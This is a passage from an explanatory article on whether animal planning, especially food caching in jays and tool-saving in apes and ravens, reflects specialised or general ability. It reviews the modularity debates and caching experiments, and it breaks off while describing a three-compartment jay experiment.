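# Specialised and general planning ability in animals

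## Planning in animals and the dispute over its scope

In the study of animal behaviour, planning means choosing an action now because it serves a future outcome that the animal represents internally. Many psychologists have held that only humans can plan in this way, but two experiments in the mid-2000s gave them reason to reconsider.

In one experiment, Nicola Clayton of the University of Cambridge and her colleagues studied western scrub-jays, North American birds of the crow family that hide food and come back for it. The jays learned that they got no breakfast in a certain place, and when they later had food to store, they hid it there, according to Science News' *Bird Plans*. In the other experiment, reported in *Apes save tools for future use*, Mulcahy and Call (2006) let bonobos and orangutans pick a tool before they could use it. More often than the baseline rate, the apes took a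 suitable tool away, kept it for an hour, or 14 hours in a further experiment, and then used it.

The jay stores food, so natural selection could have given it an ability to plan ahead that works only for food storage and would not help it save a tool or choose a route. Apes do not store food, and nothing in a wild orangutan's life resembles keeping a tube overnight to use on an apparatus in another room, so the apes' success suggests a broader ability. But the apes had already practised using these tools to get food, so they may simply have come to value the tools. Neither experiment alone can show how general the underlying ability is.

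### Future-oriented behaviour, planning and episodic foresight

Future-oriented behaviour is any behaviour whose benefit comes later, whatever mechanism produces it. For example, a ground squirrel born in spring fattens before hibernating through its first winter, though it has never experienced winter and needs no concept of cold to prepare for it. Scientific American's *Apes Able to Think Ahead* noted that many animals hoard food or build shelters, but that there is little evidence they consider the long-term results.

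Caching, the hiding of food or objects to recover them later, is future-oriented by nature, but whether it is also planning depends on what triggers it. Captive scrub-jays without suitable food will hide stones, which are no use to them later, so part of the behaviour comes from an urge to hide things. Such an evolved readiness is called a behavioural predisposition, and it can make an animal's behaviour in a task look planned when it is not.

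Keeping a tool illustrates planning more clearly. Mulcahy (2018), in *An Orangutan Hangs Up a Tool for Future Use*, studied an orangutan that used a tool to rake in food. The ape hung the tool up mostly when he could expect to need it again soon, and rarely when he could expect no further use for it. If he hung it up because he expected to use it again, he was planning. But the evidence comes from one animal, and he may have been responding to a learned sign that more food was coming.

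Saying that an animal has episodic foresight is a stronger claim, because it means the animal can imagine a particular future event, as humans do. For example, someone with a meeting on Thursday pictures a colleague objecting to the budget and packs a document that answers the objection. A person can lose this capacity and still keep a great deal of knowledge. Davies and Clayton (2024), in *Is episodic-like memory like episodic memory?*, describe Clive Wearing, a musician whose viral infection effectively destroyed his hippocampus, a brain structure on which memory for events depends. Wearing can still converse, play the organ and conduct a choir, but he cannot recall his past or imagine his future.

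An ape could therefore keep a tool because it knows that the tool goes with the apparatus and that the apparatus will be there again, without picturing tomorrow morning. Some authors would not call that planning. *Planning abilities of wild chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes troglodytes) in tool-using contexts* describes one view in which planning depends exclusively on the episodic system. Osvath and Martin-Ordas (2014), in *The future of future oriented cognition in non-humans*, question the assumption that episodic cognition is the most important process in thinking about the future. There is also a practical reason to distinguish planning from episodic cognition. The evidence for conscious recollection in humans rests on what people report, and Davies and Clayton concede that nobody may ever be able to establish such recollection in an animal that cannot report anything. Imagined futures raise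 the same difficulty, but experiments can at least approach the question of how many kinds of problem an animal can plan for.

### What researchers require before they call behaviour planning

Nobody counts a fixed routine as planning. Blackcaps, small European songbirds, inherit the direction of their migration, so chicks hatched in captivity head the same way as their parents' population, whatever surroundings they grow up in. Learned habits can be nearly as rigid. Experimenters therefore look for behaviour that changes when its likely outcome changes. Science News' *Mental Leap* describes such a check on the ape experiment, in which the researchers repeatedly showed the apes grapes and then took them away. Two of the four apes in this trial never brought the tool along and the other two seldom did, which is evidence against a blind habit of carrying things about.

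To count as planning, an action must also aim at a later outcome. *Great apes can defer exchange* uses a working definition of planning as an action taken now "with the intention to reach a future goal" and unrelated to the animal's present psychological or perceptual state. In that study, chimpanzees and orangutans selected an object and, after a considerable delay, exchanged it with a human for food. The researchers declined to call this planning because training had linked the object with food so often that the apes may have picked it for its learned value. When they later met a human, they may have repeated what had earned food before. Choosing and exchanging would then be two separate learned acts rather than steps in a plan.

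Some authors also require that the need itself lie in the future. Science News gives the example of a cat at a mouse hole, which is already hunting rather than planning a future hunt. This requirement is based on the Bischof-Köhler hypothesis, which holds that non-human animals cannot act for a need they do not feel at the time, so an animal that has just eaten will not provide for tomorrow's hunger. In *Route-planning and the comparative study of future-thinking*, Thom and Clayton (2015) explain that refuting the hypothesis became the "gold standard" in this field because an animal that can mentally experience a future scene should be able to act now on what it would want in that scene.

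The comparative psychologist Sara Shettleworth said in Science News that the jay results were the first in any animal to meet the criteria unambiguously. The ape experiment is less clear, because an ape that will want grapes tomorrow very likely also wants them when it chooses.

Requiring that the need be absent is too strict as a definition of planning, since someone who writes a shopping list while hungry is still planning. The requirement is useful in a test because present appetite cannot explain why an animal provides for a need it does not currently have. Davies and Clayton list scrub-jays, Eurasian jays and squirrel monkeys among the species that have passed such tests, and rats and rhesus macaques among those that appear to fail. They add that critics deny these tests show human-like foresight, and that some of the findings have failed to replicate.

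### The animals and their natural habits

Most of the evidence comes from great apes and corvids, the crow family, which includes jays, ravens, crows, magpies, nutcrackers and jackdaws. Most corvids cache, or store, food. *Testing two competing hypotheses for Eurasian jays' caching for the future* reports that Eurasian jays and Clark's nutcrackers survive a long, harsh season mainly on food they stored the season before. Nutcrackers and jays hide nuts and insects in thousands of small cracks or in loose soil, for hours to months. *Computational models of episodic-like memory in food-caching birds* puts their chance of recovering their own caches at 50 to 99 per cent. The birds find the caches by sight, not smell, and their searches do not fit a random search of favourite spots.

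The great apes are chimpanzees, bonobos, gorillas and orangutans. None of them relies on stored food, and they differ widely in how much they use tools.

| Animal | Caches food in the wild | Uses tools in the wild |
|---|---|---|
| Scrub-jays and Eurasian jays | Yes, heavily | No regular use |
| Ravens | Yes | No regular use |
| New Caledonian crows | Sometimes | Yes; they make stick tools to get insects out of wood |
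| Jackdaws | Hardly at all | No regular use |
| Chimpanzees | No | Yes, widely |
| Orangutans | No | Yes, in some populations |
| Bonobos | No | Rarely |

These habits determine what a test can show. A raven that saves a tool in a test is doing something no wild raven needs to do, unlike one that saves food. Jackdaws are a useful comparison because they belong to the same family as the jays but barely store food. If planning ability accompanies caching, jackdaws should have little ability to plan.

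### How the dispute arose

Some philosophers have long held that animals' minds are tied to the present. Danón (2026) reviews several versions of this view in *Animal Thought*. Michael Dummett allowed animals without language only "proto-thoughts", which they cannot detach from what they are perceiving and doing. Ruth Millikan allows that an animal's representations can concern events far off in time, but only when something the animal perceives now calls them up. A jay that stores food today for tomorrow's breakfast is awkward for Dummett's view, but less so for Millikan's, since she could say that seeing the place triggers the storing.

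After reports of planning in jays appeared in the 2000s, some critics accepted the behaviour but doubted how far it extended beyond caching. Lind (2018), in *What can associative learning do for planning?*, recounts their argument that planning studies in birds typically give caching tasks to caching specialists, so the results may come from memory adapted for storing food and be weak evidence of a general ability to plan.

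One reply to this objection was to use transfer tests, which require an animal to plan in a task its species does not meet in nature. In 2017 Can Kabadayi and Mathias Osvath reported that ravens would choose a stone that worked an apparatus, or a bottle cap that they could barter with a human, and use it after a delay. The ape experiment, published a year before the jays' breakfast study, had already used an unnatural task.

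Clayton and Thomas Suddendorf, who disagree about whether mental time travel is unique to humans, then designed a study of New Caledonian crows together. The researchers preregistered it, recording their methods before they collected the data. Davies and Clayton now consider the corvid evidence the strongest available and say the ape tool studies lack adequate controls for simple associative explanations. Clayton is partly judging her own experiments, and their review cites disagreement about the crow study, but it still matters that a sceptic helped design that study.

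### Specialised planning, general planning, or general learning

The first of three positions, specialised planning, is that the jay plans only for the kind of problem that shaped the ability. Biologists call this an adaptive specialisation, meaning a cognitive trait that selection has shaped for one recurrent ecological problem. The view fits a broader argument in *Old and New Approaches to Animal Cognition* that cognitive skills are not necessarily linked, so a species may be very good at one task and poor at another. Memory research provides suggestive evidence. Black-capped chickadees, which also cache, can remember what they stored, where and when, but Davies and Clayton report that they failed to recall the "when" in non-natural settings. If planning follows the same pattern, a jay that stores food for breakfast should do badly when it has to save a tool.

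General planning is the view that an ability to represent and serve future outcomes works across food, tools, routes and perhaps other domains. Lind, who doubts it, describes the idea as a flexible mental mechanism that can simulate different future states from current information. Its defenders need animals to succeed in transfer tests, and ravens and apes have both had some success, though on a narrow range of tasks. *Innovative multi-material tool use in the pant-hoot display of a chimpanzee* notes that earlier reports of forward planning in animals concerned only foraging and tool use. It describes a chimpanzee that stacks a tub and other materials before a vocal display, which would extend the evidence to communication, but only for one animal and over a short interval. Not everyone who credits apes with foresight attributes it to a single faculty. Osvath and Martin-Ordas see little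 doubt that great apes have future-oriented cognition, but they urge colleagues not to treat it as the expression of a select set of skills.

The remaining position is that these animals rely on general learning and do not plan. Associative learning, the forming of links between cues, actions and rewards, is common to most animals and works on almost any material. One of its effects is conditioned reinforcement, in which an object gains value because it has regularly preceded reward. An ape or a raven that has often used a tool to get food will then choose that tool over useless objects, whether or not it anticipates a later use. Lind simulated both the ape and the raven experiments with a computer model of this process. The model reproduced their key patterns, and he concluded only that a complete explanation by associative learning cannot be ruled out. The jays' breakfast test is harder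 to explain this way. As *Time in mind* notes, the birds had only powdered food, which they could not cache, until the evening of the test, so they had never been rewarded for storing food in the right room.

Failures in planning tests are no easier to interpret than successes. *Why might animals remember?* (Boyle and Brown, 2024) reports that gibbons did worse than other apes when they had to pick up a stick to drag in food. Gibbons spend much of their time in trees, and their hands are poorly shaped for lifting things off the ground. When the objects were at shoulder level, they did as well as the others. Similarly, a jay that leaves a tool behind may lack general planning, or it may just never have needed tools. The New Caledonian crow's success is hard to interpret for the opposite reason, because it makes tools in the forest and the preregistered study tested it with tools. Its success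 supports general planning only if the laboratory task and the forest task are different kinds of problem, which depends on how one distinguishes kinds of problem.

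## What "domain-specific" and "domain-general" mean

A domain is a class of problems, such as food storage, tool use or navigation. An ability is domain-specific if it works within only one domain, and domain-general if it works in many, including some that had no part in its evolution. Researchers use "specific" for several different claims, and evidence for one often gives little support to the others.

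Much of the vocabulary comes from a debate about the human mind. In 1983 the philosopher Jerry Fodor proposed that the mind contains modules, components that each handle one kind of information largely independently of the rest. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modularity of Mind* (2009) lists nine features he associated with modules, including speed, automatic operation and a fixed neural architecture. The most important is encapsulation, which means that a module cannot use information stored elsewhere in the mind. In the standard example, a visual illusion, two equal lines can still look unequal after the viewer has measured them, because the visual system cannot use that knowledge.

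Fodor thought perception and language were modular but reasoning was not, since anything a person knows may bear on a conclusion. Evolutionary psychologists later extended modularity to reasoning and planning by giving up much of his definition, including strict encapsulation. *Beyond modular and non-modular states* notes that researchers still do not agree on what a module is. It is therefore clearer to start from the separate claims people make when they call an ability specific.

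### Four meanings of "specific"

An ability is specific in origin if natural selection shaped it for one problem. It is specific in input if it works on only one kind of information, and specific in use if the animal applies it to only one goal. An ability has its own neural machinery if some part of the brain supports only that ability. The table applies these claims to a jay's foresight.

| Specific in | What this means for a jay's foresight | What would count against it |
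|---|---|---|
| Origin | It evolved because jays that stored food well survived | Relatives whose ancestors never stored food have the same ability |
| Input | It handles only information about food and hiding places | The jay plans with tools or tokens |
| Use | The jay uses it only to secure later meals | The jay plans for another end, such as safety |
| Neural machinery | A brain circuit supports it and nothing else | The same circuit is needed for unrelated tasks |

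One of these claims can be true without the others. Human face recognition, for example, could have evolved to process faces without responding only to them or having a brain region to itself. Barrett and Kurzban's 2006 paper *Modularity in Cognition* uses the anthropologist Dan Sperber's distinction between a module's proper domain, the inputs it evolved to process, and its actual domain, everything it does process. The proper domain of a face-recognition system would be human faces, while its actual domain includes anything whose shape meets the system's input conditions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the brain region that researchers once thought was reserved for faces also responds to cars and birds.

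A specialised system can also use a wide range of information. Barrett and Kurzban compare such a system to an internet search engine, which does one job but has access to the whole internet. Similarly, a jay's ability to provide for tomorrow could have evolved for caching and still use much of what the bird knows, such as where it will wake up and what food it will find there. Evidence that a jay combines several kinds of knowledge when it stores food is therefore not enough to show that it could plan anything else.

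An ability that evolved for one problem may later serve others. *Old and New Approaches to Animal Cognition* describes one such proposal, the technical intelligence hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, the great apes' complex use of tools to handle food led to an ability to make flexible plans, which their ancestors then used to manipulate one another. Bräuer and her colleagues, who wrote the paper, doubt explanations that trace a whole cluster of skills to a single cause. But the proposal is coherent, and if it is right, apes now use planning generally even though it first evolved for handling food.

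*The evolution of general intelligence* (Burkart, Schubiger and van Schaik, 2017) defines domain-specific mechanisms as ones that an animal cannot use outside the domains for which they evolved. This combines a claim about origin with a claim about use. Under this definition, showing that caching shaped the jay's foresight is not enough to show that the foresight is domain-specific. Researchers would also have to show that the jay cannot use it for anything else.

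### Two domains or any domain

"General" is just as ambiguous. In *Planning and inhibition in corvids*, Kabadayi (2017) calls human planning domain-general because people can plan across different domains. But planning in two domains is a much narrower ability than planning in any domain. The ravens he tested have shown at most something like planning in two domains, because they saved a tool and saved a token for barter.

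Success in two domains shows that an animal can plan in more than one, but not that the same ability produced both successes. A species that stores food and makes tools might have evolved a separate kind of foresight for each. The ravens' results are more informative because wild ravens neither barter nor regularly use tools, so selection is unlikely to have given them a special ability for either. But both tasks required the bird to pick a small object, keep it and trade or use it for food, and a raven could succeed at any number of such tasks yet be unable to plan a route.

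Researchers also disagree about where one domain ends and another begins. The Conversation's *Clever crows can plan for the future like humans do* groups the apes' tool-saving with the jays' caching as naturally occurring behaviour, and treats the ravens' bartering as the first departure from it. That is reasonable if the domain is "using tools", since many wild apes use them. But if the domain is "keeping a tool overnight for an apparatus in another room", the apes had already departed from their natural behaviour. The same ability therefore looks more general when domains are divided more finely.

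Barrett and Kurzban argue that no natural line separates domain-specific from domain-general mechanisms, because every mechanism accepts only some inputs. Their example is the rule of logic that lets someone conclude "Q" from "if P then Q" and "P". Fodor would call this rule domain-general because it works whether P is about food or the weather, but Barrett and Kurzban call it domain-specific because it works only on statements of the right form.

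They are right that no mechanism accepts every input, so even human planning would fail the standard of "works in any domain". But their usage doesn't help much with animals. Under it, a mechanism that could plan meals, tool use, journeys and alliances would count as domain-specific if it required every problem to be represented as an action and an outcome. The dispute about jays and apes concerns subject matter, and the useful question is how many kinds of problem an animal can plan for, and how different they are from the ones its ancestors faced.

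### A digger wasp, a food-storing bird and a learning rule

Burkart and colleagues use the digger wasp, an example from Wooldridge (1968), to illustrate behaviour that looks intelligent but is inflexible. The wasp performs a series of actions to measure a hole before placing a larva and a prey item in it. If interrupted at any point, it must start again from the beginning. The behaviour is future-oriented, but it is not planning if the wasp follows the sequence regardless of what the next step would achieve.

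The routine is specific in origin and use, since it serves only to provide for offspring. But the restart is evidence of rigidity, which is a different property. People who lose their place in a memorised poem often have to go back to the start of a verse, though reciting poetry is not an evolved specialisation. An ability can also be specialised without being rigid. A jay might adjust what it stores, and where, to each change in its circumstances, yet be unable to plan anything except food storage. Showing that jays are more flexible than wasps therefore supports the claim that they plan, but not that their planning is domain-general.

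Burkart and colleagues cite spatial memory in food-storing birds as a standard example of specialisation, because natural selection may give a species an especially strong memory for where it has stored food without improving its abilities in other contexts. *Brains, innovations, tools and cultural transmission in birds, non-human primates* lists spatial memory, birdsong and filial imprinting among the abilities that seem to be modular, with a dedicated neural substrate. Filial imprinting is the process by which a young bird becomes attached to a parent.

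A strong memory for caches could have evolved specifically for caching and still work for other things. A bird that evolved to remember thousands of hiding places might also be unusually good at remembering where it found water, or which of an experimenter's cups held a worm. To find out, researchers have to test the bird's memory for places where it has stored nothing. Even if the memory works only for caches, that is little evidence about planning, because a bird can remember where it hid a nut without having thought about the future when it hid it. Caching draws on several abilities, and memory may be specialised while the ability to anticipate future needs is not, or the other way round.

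Associative learning is clearly general. Bolhuis, Brown and colleagues (2011), in *Darwin in Mind*, call the case for it "unassailable". They point to the Rescorla–Wagner rule, which has helped to explain hundreds of experiments, on subjects as different as foraging honeybees, goldfish learning to avoid something unpleasant and people drawing inferences. The rule describes how the strength of an association changes each time a cue is followed by an outcome:

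ΔV = αβ(λ − ΣV)

Here V is the strength of the association between one cue and the outcome, and ΔV is the change in V. ΣV is the combined strength of all the cues present, and λ is the maximum strength that the outcome can support. The constants α and β set the speed of learning and depend on the cue and the outcome. Suppose a light comes before food, λ is 1 and αβ is 0.5. The association grows from 0 to 0.5 after one pairing, then to 0.75 and 0.875. Each step is smaller than the last because the light already predicts more of the food. If a tone now accompanies the light, the animal learns little about the tone because the light already predicts most of the food.

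The equation is not restricted to food, tools or places, so the same rule can work in all those domains. But animals learn some associations more easily than others. For example, they associate later nausea with a taste much more readily than with a sound. A general process can therefore have evolved biases about what to learn.

Whether an ability is general is also a separate question from whether it involves planning. The rule changes associations in response to what has already happened, so an animal could learn this way without representing a future outcome and choosing an action to bring it about. An animal that succeeds across several domains could therefore be using general planning or, as Lind's simulations illustrate, general learning without any planning.

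### Why specialisation is often the default hypothesis

Many researchers start by assuming that an animal's ability is specialised and ask others to prove that it is more general. Burkart and colleagues regard a mind made up of dedicated adaptations as the plausible starting point of vertebrate evolution, and hence as the null model against which to test claims of general intelligence. The case for this default has three premises:

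1. A species meets some problems in every generation, and natural selection favours a quick and reliable solution to each.
2. Evolution can change a modular system one part at a time, so modules evolve more easily than general abilities.
3. General processes need more costly brain tissue and less reliably produce useful behaviour.

From these it follows that specialised abilities should be common and general ones rare, so that a newly discovered ability is probably specialised.

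Food storage fits the premise about recurrent problems well, because if winter after winter kills the birds that store food inefficiently, selection has many opportunities to improve storing. Supporters add that a general problem-solver would be too slow. *Evolutionary Psychology and Normal Science* summarises one such argument by Leda Cosmides and John Tooby, which is that an animal without specialised procedures would have to evaluate every conceivable course of action and would never get round to acting. Even with only five steps and ten possible actions at each, there are 100,000 sequences to compare.

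Critics accept that animals face recurrent problems but doubt that a separate device for each is the best response. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, the philosopher Richard Samuels argued that a few general devices with access to a library of specialised programs might do as well. He also noted that a system can have access to everything an animal knows without searching through all of it. The argument that general systems are too slow therefore rules out only exhaustive search, which few defenders of general planning would propose. Speed also matters less for planning than for escaping a hawk, because a jay that stores food in the evening does not have to decide within a second.

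The claim that modules evolve more easily assumes that selection can alter one component without damaging the others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives two reasons to doubt this. First, many traits do not vary independently. Having two lungs, for example, depends on the same developmental processes that make the body symmetrical, so evolution cannot easily change the number of lungs alone. Second, brain development seems to impose similar constraints, which make it hard to enlarge one area without affecting others. Burkart and colleagues add that researchers have rarely found a specialised behaviour with its own neural unit, even in invertebrates, and that new functions seem to arise mostly through the reuse of existing neural tissue. They conclude that the argument from evolvability does not clearly favour either domain-specific or domain-general minds.

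These objections remove a reason to assume specialisation by default, before looking at the animal, but they don't show that any particular ability is general. A jay's foresight, for example, could use shared brain tissue and still work only for food.

The premise about cost and reliability is based on the fact that a general ability can lead an animal to learn useless or dangerous things, whereas an evolved response has already helped the animal's ancestors to survive. Burkart and colleagues accept this difficulty but argue that evolution can solve it by guiding a general ability rather than replacing it. Young orangutans, for example, are very wary of things they have not seen their mother or another familiar orangutan handle. They still have to learn what to do with an object, but they mostly learn about objects that a surviving adult has found worth handling. This guidance is also general,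 since it works for any object the mother uses.

The claim about brain tissue is the least certain, since Burkart and colleagues say only that general processes may need disproportionate amounts of it. If new abilities mostly reuse existing circuits, a general process might need less tissue than a series of separate modules. Humans have general intelligence, so any extra tissue it needs does not always prevent it from evolving. Burkart and colleagues expect general abilities to evolve where conditions are unpredictable, because there is then no recurring problem for a specialised solution to fit.

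Bolhuis and colleagues would instead start by assuming general processes, because they think experiments on animals fit that account more often than one based on specialised modules. These general processes include associative learning, so their view does not make general planning any more likely.

Relying on the default can also make the reasoning circular. Some philosophers argue that animal minds are modular and that human minds are a series of small extensions of them, and conclude that human minds are modular too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that the evidence for modular animal minds is too weak, and that enough small extensions could remove the modularity anyway. Studies of jays and apes are meant to provide evidence on how specialised animal minds are, so their interpretation should not assume the answer.

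### One goal or many

In *Human and animal cognition* (2007), the psychologist David Premack used the contrast between specific and general abilities to distinguish humans from other species. He argued that an animal's competence typically serves a single goal, whereas the corresponding human competence serves indefinitely many. His clearest example is teaching. Cats and meerkats teach their young only how to deal with prey, but people teach one another anything they know, including cooking, grammar and swimming. Shettleworth (2012), in *Modularity, comparative cognition and human uniqueness*, notes that Premack applied the same reasoning to planning and to transitive inference, the ability to work out that A outranks C if A outranks B and B outranks C.

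Premack's claim is about how an ability is used, so evidence about how the ability evolved cannot settle it. The variety of objects in an experiment cannot settle it either. Apes have saved tools and ravens have saved both stones and bottle caps, but in each case the animal wanted food. These experiments count against Premack if the goal is "recover the food I have hidden", but are consistent with his view if it is "get food later". The question is difficult partly because experimenters reward animals with food, which works, and so have left other goals largely unexamined. *Innovative multi-material tool use in the pant-hoot display of a chimpanzee* describes a possible exception, an animal that stacks materials before a vocal display and may be planning for a social end.

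An animal's behaviour also may not show everything it could do. A meerkat may teach only prey-handling because it can teach nothing else, or because prey-handling is the only thing a pup needs help with. Observations in the wild fit both explanations. To tell them apart, an experimenter would have to give the animal a new goal and a reason to pursue it.

Shettleworth distinguishes between what a behaviour achieves and how the animal represents the situation. An adult meerkat's behaviour can help a pup learn even if the adult has no idea what the pup does not know. Similarly, in planning, an animal and a person may both provide for tomorrow while only the person represents it. A difference in the number of goals might then reflect a difference in representation, since an animal that does not represent the outcome of its action has no obvious way to use that action to achieve a different outcome.

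Shettleworth describes human cognition as a mosaic of modular and general processes, some unique to humans and others shared with other species. *Evolution of Domain-Generality* defends a similar view, in which general mechanisms such as working memory solve new problems and exist alongside more specialised mechanisms. If animal minds are mosaics too, it makes little sense to ask whether a jay's whole mind is specialised. Its memory for caches may be specialised while its associative learning is general, and neither fact determines whether it can plan for anything other than storing food.

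### Evolved modules and learned modules

An ability that now operates like a module may have a general origin. In *Is the Mind a System*, the philosopher Peter Carruthers separates whether the mind has a modular structure from whether natural selection produced that structure or each individual builds it through general learning. Burkart and colleagues draw a similar distinction in animals between primary and secondary modules.

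Primary modules are evolved adaptations that develop in much the same way in every normal member of a species. Young cats, for example, tend to respond to small moving objects with some of the movements used in hunting. They practise these movements, but do not have to learn that small moving things are worth pouncing on. Secondary modules are skills that an individual learns and practises until they become automatic. People who have solved many algebraic equations can apply a familiar method with little effort, although algebra is too recent for natural selection to have produced a module for it.

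Once a skill is automatic, its speed and ease don't show whether it evolved or was learned. Chimpanzees from communities that use tools automatically see a stick as a possible tool, but genetically indistinguishable chimpanzees from communities without tool use do not. This suggests that the tool-users learned the skill through experience, although someone who saw only them might conclude that chimpanzees had evolved a module for recognising tools. Burkart and colleagues therefore recommend comparing skills between individuals and between genetically similar populations. Primary modules, which evolved, should be much the same throughout a species, while secondary modules, which are acquired through experience, should differ with what each animal has had the chance to learn.

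Variation is useful but not conclusive evidence. Burkart and colleagues acknowledge that even face perception, a textbook example of a module, depends on experience. An evolved ability to plan for food might likewise fail to develop in a bird that had never had anything to store. To tell a specialised ability from a general one, researchers need to know how the skill develops as well as how the adult performs.

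A general planning ability can produce a narrow skill. Suppose a captive ape gradually works out that tools are worth keeping and, after hundreds of trials, keeps them without hesitation. Its skill would now be fast, reliable and confined to tools, but the ability that produced it might have worked equally well for storing food or choosing a route.

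## Food caching as a specialised form of foresight

Food storage is the most likely example of specialised foresight in animals, and the case for specialisation begins with memory. Chickadees and tits, which are small woodland birds, often hide a single seed or insect at each site, such as a furrow in bark or a cluster of conifer needles. *Behavioural and neural bases of orientation* reports that they may hide food anywhere in a winter home range of about 10 to 30 hectares, and that in the wild they do not reuse a site. A Clark's nutcracker may store food in October and recover it up to nine months later.

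If natural selection has improved memory for cache locations, species that depend more on stored food should remember places better. A comparison of four species in the crow family fits this prediction. Nutcrackers and pinyon jays, which depend most on stored seeds, had more accurate spatial memory than western scrub-jays and Mexican jays. Researchers tested the birds both on recovering caches and on a version of the radial maze, in which an animal has to remember which places it has already visited.

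Boyle and Brown note that memory for caches depends on the hippocampus, as human episodic memory does. In 1989 two research groups, led by John Krebs and David Sherry, reported that food-storing songbirds have a larger hippocampus than non-storing ones, relative to the size of the body and the rest of the forebrain. Many biologists came to see this as the model case of a brain structure shaped by one ecological problem.

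Johan Bolhuis and Euan Macphail disputed it in *A critique of the neuroecology of learning and memory* (2001). They argued that storing species did not consistently do better than non-storing species on spatial tasks, and that the link between hippocampus size and memory was inconsistent. They also objected that knowing what a memory system is useful for does not reveal how it works. A nutcracker could have the same kind of memory as a pigeon, but more of it. The comparison of four corvids does not answer this objection, since it shows a difference in accuracy, not in mechanism. The comparison also covers only four species, which differ in more than their diets.

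Even if Bolhuis and Macphail were wrong on every point, the specialisation would be in memory rather than foresight. *Episodic memory in animals?* (Zentall, 2025) describes the best-known experiment on what jays remember. Scrub-jays prefer wax worms to peanuts, but worms decay. Jays that had learned this searched for their worms four hours after hiding them, but much less after 124 hours. They remembered what they had hidden, where, and how long ago.

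A simple memory system may be enough for food caching, because it can keep track of stored food without anticipating anything. *Remembering the “when”* describes memory models that learn by strengthening connections between units that are active together. Its simulations involved about 20,000 caching events, with three kinds of food and 1,000 possible sites.

Birds can also have difficulty using their memory of caches for a new purpose. In one experiment, nutcrackers that had to return to their own cache sites did so accurately, but those that had to avoid the sites showed no sign of learning to. Nutcrackers can learn to avoid remembered places in some other memory tasks, so the difficulty seems specific to caches. To find evidence of planning, researchers have to look at what a bird does when it stores food.

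### Raby's breakfast experiments

Caroline Raby, Clayton and their colleagues did this in their 2007 breakfast study. They confined each scrub-jay for two hours on six consecutive mornings, three of them in a compartment that always contained food and three in one that never did. The birds could eat freely for the rest of the day, but in the evening they got only powdered food.

On the sixth evening, the researchers gave the jays whole pine nuts and let them into both compartments, each with a sand-filled tray. The birds had not expected this chance to store food and did not get another. National Geographic's *Bird-brained jays can plan for the future* reports that the jays put three times as many nuts in the compartment without breakfast as in the other.

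Raby saw a simpler explanation. The jays had been hungry in one compartment, so they might have come to associate it with hunger and stored food there for that reason. She therefore ran a second experiment in which the birds had breakfast every morning, always peanuts in one compartment and pellets in the other. In the evening they could store either food in either compartment. Sohn reports in *A meal plan for birds* that the jays tended to store peanuts where they had been getting pellets, and pellets where they had been getting peanuts. An association between one compartment and hunger cannot explain this, since the birds had been fed in both.

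The evidence is thin, however. The first experiment had eight birds, and each made its choice once.

### Storing food the bird does not currently want

Related experiments separated what a bird wants now from what it will want later by using specific satiety, the loss of appetite for a food the animal has just eaten a lot of. Correia, Dickinson and Clayton fed scrub-jays one food before they could store food and a different one before they could recover it. Suppose a jay fills up on pine nuts and can then store pine nuts or kibble. If it will fill up on kibble before recovery, it should store the pine nuts, even though it has no appetite for them now.

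Cheke and Clayton (2011), in *Eurasian jays (Garrulus glandarius) overcome their current desires*, report that a second species, the Eurasian jay, could distinguish between two future desires and store food appropriately for each, despite a conflicting appetite at the time. On the first trial the jays stored less of the food they had just eaten, but on the second and third trials they overcame their current appetite and stored the food they would want when they recovered it.

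Thomas Suddendorf and Michael Corballis were not persuaded by the scrub-jay result. According to *Indicators and Criteria of Consciousness in Animals and Intelligent Machines*, they objected that the birds did not prefer to store the food that would become more desirable, so they had not anticipated a future desire for it. Cheke and Clayton present their experiment as an answer to criticisms of the earlier work. A separate problem is that the scrub-jays switched only after recovering their first caches, so they may have learned from what happened at recovery.

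### Three explanations

*Testing two competing hypotheses for Eurasian jays’ caching for the future*, by Piero Amodio and colleagues, sets out three explanations for these results.

The future planning hypothesis is that the bird remembers what food it found, where and when, uses that memory to predict what it will find there next time, and stores the food that will be missing.

The second explanation, the mnemonic association hypothesis, is that the learning happens at recovery. When a jay recovers food it wants, it remembers having hidden that food there, and this makes it more likely to do the same again. An experiment by de Kort and colleagues shows this kind of learning. Jays hid worms in one tray, and the experimenters moved the worms to another tray before the birds came back. After two such trials, the jays preferred to store in the tray where the worms had turned up. A bird that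 learns this way needs a good memory of what it did, but when storing food it only has to repeat what worked before.

Compensatory caching is a rule for spreading food around, in which a bird stores less of a food where it has often found that food and more where it has rarely found it. Shettleworth, who had called the jay results unambiguous, also suggested this rule. It makes ecological sense because a thief that raids one place cannot take all of one kind of food. Field observations also provide some support. Observers never saw wild American crows hide walnuts near the trees the nuts came from, and the birds carried some of them up to two kilometres away.

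Amodio and colleagues describe how the rule could work. For each food, a bird gives every site a weight, w, and prefers to store at sites with higher weights. Before it has found any peanuts at sites A, B and C, the weights for peanuts are equal:

wA = wB = wC

If it then finds peanuts at A, that weight falls:

wA < wB = wC

The bird now stores its peanuts mostly at B and C. It can do this without expecting to be at any of these sites tomorrow.

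| Explanation | What determines where the bird stores | Raby's breakfast experiments | Switching foods after the first recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future planning | What it expects to lack at each place | Explains them | Explains it |
| Association formed at recovery | What it found when it recovered earlier caches | Cannot explain them | Explains it |
| Compensatory caching | How often it has found each food at each place | Explains them | Does not explain it alone |

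Learning at recovery cannot explain Raby's results because her jays had never stored or recovered food in the experiment before. Compensatory caching can explain both of her experiments. In the first, the birds had found food in only one compartment, so under this rule they would store the pine nuts in the other. In the second, each compartment had a low weight for the food served there and a higher weight for the other food, so the birds would store the other food there.

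Neither alternative explains all the experiments, but Amodio and colleagues point out that the two together do. The future planning hypothesis is simpler because it is a single explanation, but this is a weak reason to prefer it. The two alternatives are compatible, and a bird could plausibly both have an evolved rule about where to put food and learn from experience.

Compensatory caching would also be an adaptive specialisation, since only animals that store food can use it. If compensatory caching explains Raby's results, caching in jays is specialised but is not planning.

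### Eurasian jays in three compartments

In Raby's experiment, the compartment where a bird had previously lacked a food was also the one where it should expect to lack that food the next day, so planning and compensatory caching would produce the same behaviour. Amodio and colleagues, who included Clayton, devised a schedule under which the two would produce opposite patterns.

Nine Eurasian jays took part, though only six completed each of two experiments. On nine consecutive mornings, each jay spent 15 minutes in one of three compartments, visiting them in a fixed order (A, B, C) on a three-day cycle. The food alternated between powdered peanuts and powdered macadamia nuts on a two-day cycle. The table shows the sequence for a jay that started in compartment A with peanuts.

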